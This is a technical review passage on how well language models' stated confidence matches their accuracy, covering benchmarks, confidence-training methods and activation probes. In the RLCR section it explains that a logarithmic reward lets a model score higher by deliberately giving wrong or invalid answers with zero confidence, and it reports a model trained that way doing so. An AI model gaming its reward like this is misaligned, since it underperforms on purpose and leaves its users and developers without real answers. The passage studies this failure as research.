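*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning improves stated confidence by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five question sets, including GPQA and SimpleQA.

When reasoning effort increased from low to high, accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and ECE rose by much more than accuracy did. If the GPQA figures are percentage points, average confidence on GPQA must have risen by about five points. More reasoning seems to have raised confidence on both sets, but accuracy rose faster than confidence only on GPQA. This makes sense if a model can derive an answer by reasoning but often can't recover a missing fact that way.

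Mei and colleagues also analyzed separately the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. A wrong capacitance may therefore come with higher confidence after a long derivation than after a short one.

However, when Zeng and colleagues kept the settings fixed and compared answers of different lengths on the two science sets, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. This is probably because models write more when a problem is hard for them. Mei and colleagues instead changed the reasoning effort on the same questions, which is better evidence about how extra reasoning affects confidence.

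### When a second look helps

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a second-turn question lowered the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.625 to 0.515 but raised DeepSeek-R1's from 0.324 to 0.551. It also raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on GPQA from 0.082 to 0.119.

Mei and colleagues gave the earlier reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new confidence score but not a new answer. A neutral request to reconsider raised average ECE on SimpleQA, but explicitly asking the model to find flaws lowered it on both SimpleQA and GPQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved most on SimpleQA, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

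The result with the neutral request is consistent with the result for R1 in the study by Zeng and colleagues. As with P(True), a model that rereads its own reasoning may treat it as support for the answer unless the prompt tells it to look for mistakes. But even the critical prompt made Claude worse, so a chemist would need to test such a prompt on the particular model before relying on it.

### A score for deciding whether to answer

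*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on SimpleQA, AIME and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. It introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how useful stated confidence is for deciding whether to accept an answer.

Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence $s$ is at least some threshold $t$. Accepting a right answer earns 1, accepting a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and rejecting any answer earns 0. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a score of

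$$s \;\text{ for a right answer}, \qquad s + \ln(1-s) \;\text{ for a wrong one.}$$

A wrong answer given with 0.5 confidence scores −0.19, while one given with 0.9 scores −1.40 and one with 0.99 scores −3.62. On average, a model gets the best score by stating its true chance of being right. A user who rejects every answer scores 0, so a negative average means that relying on the model's stated confidence is worse than rejecting every answer.

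All 12 models had negative scores on SimpleQA and positive ones on MedQA. Their ECE was 0.49–0.84 on SimpleQA, 0.03–0.14 on MedQA and 0.06–0.85 on AIME. MedQA's multiple-choice format and the models' high accuracy on it account for much of the gap. DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of MedQA questions and 30% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its average confidence was only about ten points lower on SimpleQA.

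GPT-oss-120B, a reasoning model, was well calibrated on derivations and poorly calibrated on recall, with an ECE of 0.07 on AIME and 0.59 on SimpleQA. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, was poorly calibrated on both, with ECEs of 0.74 and 0.71. The earlier comparison found much the same pattern with different models and prompts.

Comparing the two studies also shows how much the procedure affects measured calibration. DeepSeek-R1 answered about 30% of SimpleQA correctly in both, but its ECE was 0.32 in one and 0.53 in the other. R1 rarely declined to answer, so leaving out unanswered questions cannot explain most of the gap. Different prompts are a likelier cause, though the two groups may also have used different versions of the model.

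Top-K prompts greatly reduced confident errors on SimpleQA. Asking for three guesses raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from −2.97 to −0.25, and all five models that Wu and colleagues tested this way improved. But the ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed, so the prompt mostly lowered the models' stated confidence without making wrong answers easier to find.

It is doubtful that this would help with multi-step problems. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, the top-K prompt had a lower ECE than chain-of-thought on professional law (0.17 against 0.40) but a higher one on GSM8K (0.20 against 0.10). The top-K prompt did not ask for written reasoning, which probably matters more for arithmetic than for law.

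Wu and colleagues also fitted a correction to the confidence scores for some SimpleQA answers and applied it to others. Llama's ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.015. Its Behavioral Alignment Score rose to 0.024, but giving every answer a confidence of 0.194, the model's overall accuracy, would yield about 0.020 on the same measure. The corrected confidence scores were therefore calibrated but of little use for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

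### Forecasts of experimental results

Some science questions require a model to predict a result that it can neither recall nor derive with certainty. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast the outcomes of 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All came from papers published after 31 March 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. One question is which antifreeze chemical gives a marine worm's larvae the best chance of surviving freezing, and the correct answer is that all the chemicals tested do equally well.

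The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right on 14–26% of questions. Human experts, each working in their own field, were right on about 20%. Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. In the terms used here, the models' ratings had almost no discrimination, though Sehwag and colleagues call this poor calibration.

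Sehwag and colleagues found that the models were clearly more accurate on questions that experts had rated as more feasible to predict. The questions were therefore not all equally unpredictable for the models, but the models' own ratings did not identify the easier ones. Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and left confidence roughly unchanged.

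The experts' 80% accuracy at the top level comes from at most about a fifth of their answers, since they were right on 20% overall and on at least about 5% at every level. Chemistry was their weakest subject, with 8.8% correct, or about nine of roughly 100 questions. The result for all subjects together is therefore little evidence of how well chemists can tell which chemistry forecasts to trust.

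SciPredict is much stronger evidence than ChemBench that confidence ratings can fail in science, because ChemBench's result for GPT-4 on chemical safety rests on only seven questions. But ChemBench covers established chemistry, while SciPredict tests forecasts of experiments, which are much harder than calculating an equilibrium. Stated confidence also ranked answers fairly well on GPQA, so the failure on forecasts may not extend to problems with a definite derivation.

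### Frontier models in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is one of the few science-heavy tests with calibration figures for recent models. Each model states a confidence with every answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. If half the answers fall in bins with no gap and half in bins with a 40-point gap, ECE is 20 points and the root-mean-square error is about 28.

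When the test came out in early 2025, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported significantly lower calibration errors for these two models than for earlier ones. In August 2025 the most accurate entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was right on 25% of questions, with a calibration error of 50 points. By late 2026 the leader's accuracy had risen to 55%, but its calibration error was still 39 points.

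Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these results for models available by May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is about what a model would get by stating 97% confidence in every answer. But a newer entry on the Scale Labs leaderboard has almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, and an error of 20 points. A model can therefore get about half the questions wrong without being so poorly calibrated.

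Mistakes in the answer key inflate some of these errors. Wikiwand cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the test's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If so, a model that was always right and always certain would appear overconfident by about 30 percentage points on those questions. The test's makers have since started a version that they correct regularly.

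## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Wu and colleagues found that a better prompt lowered Llama's stated confidence on SimpleQA without making its wrong answers easier to find. Instead of changing the prompt, developers can train the model on questions whose answers they know. One method trains the model to imitate confidence scores that researchers have worked out in advance. Another uses reinforcement learning, where the model states its own confidence and receives a reward that depends on both that confidence and whether the answer was right.

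Some of this training uses only trivia, so a chemist needs to know whether a model trained this way will also state calibrated confidence on equilibrium calculations.

### Imitating scores built from repeated answers

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B by imitation. They built the target for each training question in four steps:

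1. Sample ten answers and find the most common one.
2. Calculate its share of the ten, $s$. This is the answer agreement.
3. Look up $a(s)$, the accuracy of the most common answer over all questions in the dataset with the same agreement.
4. Add a small random number between −0.05 and 0.05, so that the model doesn't learn only a few fixed values.

The model then learns to write its most common answer followed by this score. Suppose that on each of 200 physics questions, eight of the model's ten attempts give the same answer, and that answer is right for 70 of the questions. The target confidence for all 200 is about 0.35, although the agreement is 0.8.

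Step 3 matters a lot for calibration. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped it and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw agreement, ECE on new questions from the datasets used in training was 0.23–0.40, versus 0.04–0.08 with it. AUROC was almost the same either way.

The trained model needs only one answer to produce a confidence score. On new questions from the three training sets, that score ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as agreement among ten samples from the original model did. The AUROCs were 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83 for the trained model's score and 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79 for agreement. Training hardly changed accuracy, because the model was imitating its own answers, including the wrong ones, so the better ranking can't be a side effect of better answers.

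Like agreement itself, such a target cannot reveal a mistake that all ten answers share, because when all ten agree, the target is the average accuracy of all unanimous answers, which may be high.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* with a method they call confidence-supervised fine-tuning. The target confidence is the share of the model's ten attempts that are correct, so ten identical wrong answers give a target of 0. They train the model only on the confidence score, which leaves its reasoning and answers unconstrained.

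### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

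$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is a penalty for any gap between stated confidence and the true probability. It is zero only when $q = p$, so accurate confidence gives the highest expected reward. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6, 0.27 if it states 0.9 and 0.20 if it states 1.

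A model that states its true chance of being right, $p$, gets an average reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If B has a 60% chance of being right and C has a 40% chance, the average reward is 0.36 for choosing B and only 0.16 for choosing C.

Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, an answer given with an honest confidence of 60% would score −0.24 on average, while an empty answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

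Not every proper scoring rule works in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, the reward is $1 + \ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest model then earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is −0.19 at $p = 0.5$ and stays below zero until $p$ reaches about 0.65. On any harder question, the model would score higher by deliberately answering wrong with a confidence of 0.

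Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small prediction game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer and was never right, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The danger was smaller on ordinary questions. A model trained with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA questions was right 59.5% of the time, against 62.1% with the Brier score, and showed no sign of deliberate errors.

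These calculations describe the best possible behaviour on the training questions. They do not guarantee that training will produce that behaviour, or that the model will behave the same way on other questions.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe one obstacle, which is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. Before such training, three reasoning models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. They prove that the training pressure to state a particular value more often is proportional to how often the model already states it.

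For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.9 in 99 of 100 attempts and 0.3 in the other. The pressure towards 0.3 is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time. When Wang, Luo and colleagues applied RLCR to the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

To fix this, they train the model by imitation before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result, 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. They then select responses so that every target value is equally common. In tests with five reinforcement learning methods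 on 16 sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, this imitation stage improved both calibration and discrimination.

### From trivia to scientific facts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early transfer test in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small and long-outdated model, on TriviaQA to write paragraphs containing phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance".

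Llama first wrote several paragraphs in response to each request, and another model, Claude 2, summarised them into one paragraph, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. Llama learned to imitate these summaries and was then trained with reinforcement learning. A reader model read each new paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. This version of the logarithmic reward does not favour deliberate errors, because a useless paragraph leaves the correct answer with a very low probability.

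For the tests on question sets, Band and colleagues used a language model as the reader and told it to rely only on the paragraph. For biographies, they scored each claim separately. The table compares the two stages with a model they trained to be accurate but not to express confidence. The accuracy figures are for the fully trained model.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE, no confidence training | ECE after imitation | ECE after reinforcement learning |
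|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.7 | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 65.7 | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.9 | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.9 | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 46.8 | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

Calibration improved on every set, including the four the model had not trained on. With human readers on TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.116, close to the result with the simulated reader.

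The choice of comparison model may make the improvement look larger. That model's ECE almost exactly equals its error rate on each set, so the evaluation in effect treated all its claims as certain, and any sensible expression of doubt would have improved on that. The further gain from reinforcement learning, 0.035–0.100 on the new sets, is a stricter test.

The fully trained model was also much better calibrated on new trivia than on science. ECE was 0.088 on Jeopardy, a set of quiz-show questions, but 0.213 on SciQ and 0.342 on BioASQ. Accuracy fell from 65% on TriviaQA to 57% on SciQ and 39% on BioASQ. If the remaining calibration error was all overconfidence, average confidence on the three datasets was 75%, 78% and 73%. The model seems to have learned a level of confidence suited to trivia and kept roughly that level on harder questions.

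SciQ and BioASQ cover different topics from the biographies but still mostly test recall. Band and colleagues therefore showed that confidence training can transfer from one kind of recall to another, but they did not test whether it transfers to derivations.

### From trivia to calculation

Steyvers and colleagues trained separate models on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and one on all three. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with college-level questions in physics, chemistry, law and other subjects, usually with ten answer options. Training on TriviaQA alone and testing on the other two sets comes close to testing whether calibration learned on factual recall carries over to scientific questions.

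Each cell in the table gives the value before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B, ECE | Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
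| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.51 → 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.65 |

Training on trivia lowered ECE on both other datasets, but by less than any other training did, and it barely improved ranking on MMLU-Pro. In both models, training on school arithmetic improved both measures on MMLU-Pro more than training on trivia did.

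GPT-4.1-mini reached an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.76 on GSM8K after training on other GSM8K questions. The trivia-trained version had an ECE of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.63. Its accuracy also fell from 21% to 6%, so its AUROC is based on only about 60 right answers. It is unclear why its accuracy fell so far, and Llama's fell only from 30% to 27%.

The way the targets work may explain the poor transfer. On the full TriviaQA set, agreement among GPT-4.1-mini's answers was already close to calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08. On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, agreement was far higher than accuracy, with ECEs of 0.27 and 0.29. A model trained only on trivia learns how agreement relates to accuracy on trivia. It will be overconfident on arithmetic if it applies the same conversion there, because the same level of agreement goes with lower accuracy.

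Some features of the experiment limit this conclusion. For GPT-4.1-mini, the trivia training set had 800 questions and the others had 2,000, so the smaller set may explain part of trivia's disadvantage. Steyvers and colleagues also removed many questions with unanimous answers from the training and test sets, which made the tests harder than the originals. Models had to give an answer and a confidence score without writing out any steps, so the results concern confidence in quick answers and provide little evidence about confidence in a worked equilibrium calculation.

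The version of GPT-4.1-mini trained on all three datasets was also tested on three new ones. On MetaMedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18, a much smaller drop than on TriviaQA, where it fell from 0.41 to 0.08. ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. AUROC improved by 0.04–0.06 on all three new datasets.

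The rise on TruthfulQA probably came from underconfidence. The model was right on about 80% of these two-option questions and was fairly well calibrated before training. It then trained on datasets where its answers were usually much less accurate, which would have taught it to state lower confidence in general. Its ranking of the answers still improved, from 0.67 to 0.73.

### From reading and mathematics to graduate science

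Damani and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning. They used RLCR to train two versions of the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Each version answered, then wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and then a confidence score.

One version trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but removed one or both of the necessary ones in two-thirds of the examples. The model had to notice when the evidence was incomplete, so this was mainly a reading task. The other version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

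The table shows results on sets outside each version's training. A dash marks a set that belongs to the training domain.

| Test set | ECE before training | ECE after HotpotQA | ECE after mathematics | AUROC before training | AUROC after HotpotQA | AUROC after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| SimpleQA | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
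| CommonsenseQA | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| GPQA | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| MATH-500 | 0.49 | 0.19 | – | 0.59 | 0.72 | – |
| GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.20 | – | 0.52 | 0.74 | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.53 | – | 0.18 | 0.54 | – | 0.61 |

On GPQA, the test set closest to a hard chemistry problem, ECE fell by more than two-thirds after training on HotpotQA and by even more after training on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same two datasets instead raised ECE slightly, to 0.60 and 0.53 respectively.

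Training hardly improved ranking on GPQA. After HotpotQA training, the AUROC was 0.55 with a margin of error of 0.05, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. The model answered 41.5% of questions correctly, and its Brier score was 0.27, worse than the 0.243 it would have received by giving every answer a confidence of 0.415. After mathematics training, the Brier score was 0.26, also worse than the 0.246 that a constant confidence would have given.

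Lucky guesses explain part of the low AUROC. A model that solved 22% of the four-option questions and guessed on the rest would also be right on 41.5%. Even if it knew exactly which questions it had solved, its AUROC would be about 0.77, because it could not tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. The trained models scored far below this.

Model size may matter more than the kind of question. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.79 on a hard subset of GPQA without any confidence training. A model with 7 billion parameters may be too weak at graduate physics to detect its own errors. The version trained on HotpotQA did much better on MATH-500, where its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.72, so confidence training on a reading task can improve ranking on multi-step problems.

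Damani and colleagues also measured the effects of the reward and the written analysis separately. Averaged over the six datasets other than HotpotQA, ECE was 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.39 when that model also wrote an analysis. With the RLCR reward, it was 0.26 without the analysis and 0.21 with it, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Starting the mathematics version's training with 500 examples of analysis written by DeepSeek-R1 raised its AUROC on GPQA to 0.60 and lowered its ECE to 0.08, but its accuracy dropped from 43% to 33%. Damani and colleagues found that on non-mathematical questions, the model often reasoned to the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy across the non-mathematical datasets.

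### Two families of task

*Confidence is Not Universal* (2026) argues that no single kind of confidence training works for all tasks. It divides question sets into two families, those that require reasoning and those whose answers the model has to retrieve or copy. Confidence training transferred within each family, but training on retrieval and copying did not transfer to reasoning, and training across families made both calibration and accuracy worse.

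Jang and colleagues provide an example of transfer between reasoning tasks. They trained two small models on GSM8K and tested them on the competition-style mathematics problems in MATH-500 and the school science questions in ARC-Challenge. Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, they let the models reason first.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 68.7 → 71.3 | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.51 → 0.81 |
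| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 41.2 → 56.6 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 65.4 → 69.5 | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.54 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 67.9 → 69.6 | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH-500 | 55.0 → 56.4 | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 52.1 → 56.8 | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.54 → 0.62 |

The Llama model transferred well to school science questions from ARC-Challenge on both measures, although only some of those questions need several steps. On MATH-500, about half of the drop in Llama's ECE came from better accuracy, assuming the model was never underconfident. Qwen's ranking did not improve on MATH-500.

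The higher accuracy is surprising because Jang and colleagues trained the models only on confidence scores. The trained Llama wrote longer answers and checked its work more often when its confidence was low. *Confidence is Not Universal* reports similar behaviour after confidence training on reasoning tasks.

The proposed fix for the failure to transfer between families is to separate uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about whether the model has found the right piece of evidence. *Confidence is Not Universal* calls the second kind evidence localization uncertainty. With this separation, ordinary imitation training was enough to restore transfer.

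Suppose a chemist gives a model a long table of equilibrium constants and asks for the concentration of a product. The model may pick the constant for the wrong temperature, or it may pick the right one and make a mistake in the algebra. If the model was trained to state its confidence only on copying tasks, it may have learned to judge only the risk of picking the wrong constant. That risk almost disappears if the question states the constant, so the model could become very confident however difficult the algebra is.

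*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares models under several conditions, such as partial loss of memory, shortened reasoning and access to supporting evidence. Models with similar accuracy often had very different levels of overconfidence depending on where their ability came from. So matching a trivia set and a chemistry set for difficulty would not be enough to make a confidence method work equally well on both.

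### Why the tests disagree

*Confidence is Not Universal* seems to conflict with the RLCR results, in which training on HotpotQA, a reading task, improved both calibration and ranking on mathematics. One reason may be that HotpotQA does not clearly belong to either family, since its questions require finding facts and then combining them. The training also differed, in that RLCR rewarded right answers and let the model write out its reasoning and doubts. This may have encouraged the model to examine each problem instead of learning what confidence usually looks like on one kind of question.

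What counts as a "new domain" also varies widely between tests. Going from TriviaQA to Jeopardy changes little more than the source of the questions, while going to SciQ changes the topic. GSM8K requires arithmetic, and GPQA changes the topic, the reasoning and the answer format together. Of the experiments with detailed results, only the one by Steyvers and colleagues trained a model on recall alone and tested it on calculation, and its results were among the weakest.

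Confidence training may also transfer better when it covers several domains, as Steyvers and colleagues conclude. Their evidence comes mainly from a second task, in which the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one question set brought little improvement on the others, while training on all three improved performance on the medical, legal and TruthfulQA questions. But the single-set and three-set models were evaluated on different tests, so the difference in results could be partly or wholly due to the tests.

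Combining the two confidence tasks gave clearer results because the test sets stayed the same. After training on both, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.79 on the medical questions, compared with 0.18 and 0.75 after training on stated confidence alone. Training only on comparisons did not improve stated confidence, even though both tasks require the model to judge its own answers.

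Much of the remaining disagreement depends on which measure is used, because ECE can fall a long way when a model becomes less confident about everything, even if its confidence is no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The results on GPQA after RLCR and on MMLU-Pro after trivia training seem to fit this pattern.

Lowering confidence on all questions improves calibration on hard sets and worsens it on easy ones. After HotpotQA training, the RLCR model answered 12% of SimpleQA questions and 91% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout the first set and underconfident throughout the second, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. The general drop in confidence also explains why ECE on CommonsenseQA rose to 0.30 while ranking improved.

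Wang, Luo and colleagues found the same pattern within mathematics. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. So a model can misjudge the difficulty of a new set even in the subject it was trained on.

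## Predicting correctness from internal activations

A probe uses a model's activations to estimate whether its answer is right. It leaves the model unchanged, unlike confidence training, which changes what the model writes. Like stated confidence, a probe needs only one answer, but it also needs access to the activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models.

### How researchers build a probe

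Building and testing a probe takes five steps:

1. Put several thousand questions to a model and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For every answer, record the activations at one layer of the network and one token. In Qwen 2.5 7B this gives a list of 3,584 numbers.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the mark from this list.
4. Test the classifier on other questions from the same dataset.
5. Apply it, without refitting, to a different dataset.

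The classifier is usually a logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations, the confidence score is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum and $b$ is a constant. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 0, the confidence is 0.5, and if it is 2, the confidence is about 0.88. Papers often call $w$ a "truth direction" or "correctness direction".

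Changing $b$ does not reorder the scores, so AUROC depends only on $w$. Fitting sets $b$ so that average confidence matches accuracy on the training questions. If accuracy is much higher or lower on a new dataset, a probe can still rank the model's answers well but be badly calibrated.

The choice of token also matters. At the end of the question, the model has not yet written anything, so a probe there gives every attempt at the capacitor problem the same score. That score may reflect how hard the problem is, but it cannot reflect a mistake in one particular solution, which a probe at the end of the answer could detect.

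### From P(IK) to semantic entropy probes

Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True), also built an early predictor of this kind, called P(IK) for "the probability that I know". They trained the model itself to estimate from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, whereas a probe only reads activations. After training on trivia, P(IK) could partly distinguish problems the model got right from those it got wrong in arithmetic, word problems and code, but it was poorly calibrated on new tasks.

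In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained linear probes on four small models' answers to ten datasets. They found that the probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for probes trained and tested on the same dataset and for a score based on token probabilities.

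| Score | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Probing activations at the answer instead of the question raised AUROC by 0.06–0.09 on trivia and by 0.20–0.23 on mathematics. This makes sense if whether a model recalls a fact is mostly determined before it starts writing, while whether it solves a math problem depends more on what it writes.

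Probes did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. There, they rarely beat the lowest token probability, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly cases where the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics was better in one direction than the other, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why.

Their transfer scores are also generous, because they reversed the ranking whenever a probe ranked wrong answers above right ones. An AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7, and no score could fall below 0.5. A chemist without marked answers would not know to reverse the ranking.

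Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to detect different patterns of error. AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for questions where the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for those where it kept giving the same wrong one. Checking whether sampled answers agree also misses these repeated errors.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so they didn't need an answer key for training. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated their semantic entropy. The probe learned to predict whether this entropy was high or low from a single answer's activations. Once trained, it doesn't require repeated sampling, but it detected errors less well than sampling did.

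These probes transferred better to new datasets than probes trained on correctness. But they were tested only on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ and SQuAD (questions about supplied passages), none of which includes derivations. Their training target also misses errors that appear in every sample.

### Trivia-trained probes on mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) tested question-only probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found each probe's direction by subtracting the average activations before wrong answers from the average before right ones, which is simpler than logistic regression. The probes rank questions but don't give probabilities, so they have an AUROC but no ECE. They were trained on TriviaQA and tested on five other datasets.

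| Test set | Typical question | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Name of the four Hindu holy books | 0.73–0.83 |
| Cities | Country of a given city | 0.73–0.88 |
| Notable people | Year of birth | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic medals | Country that won a given event | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums | 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K | School word problem with several steps | 0.50–0.60 |

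The need for several steps is a more likely cause of this failure than arithmetic alone, because the probes did as well on simple sums as on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe it as a failure to transfer from facts to arithmetic.

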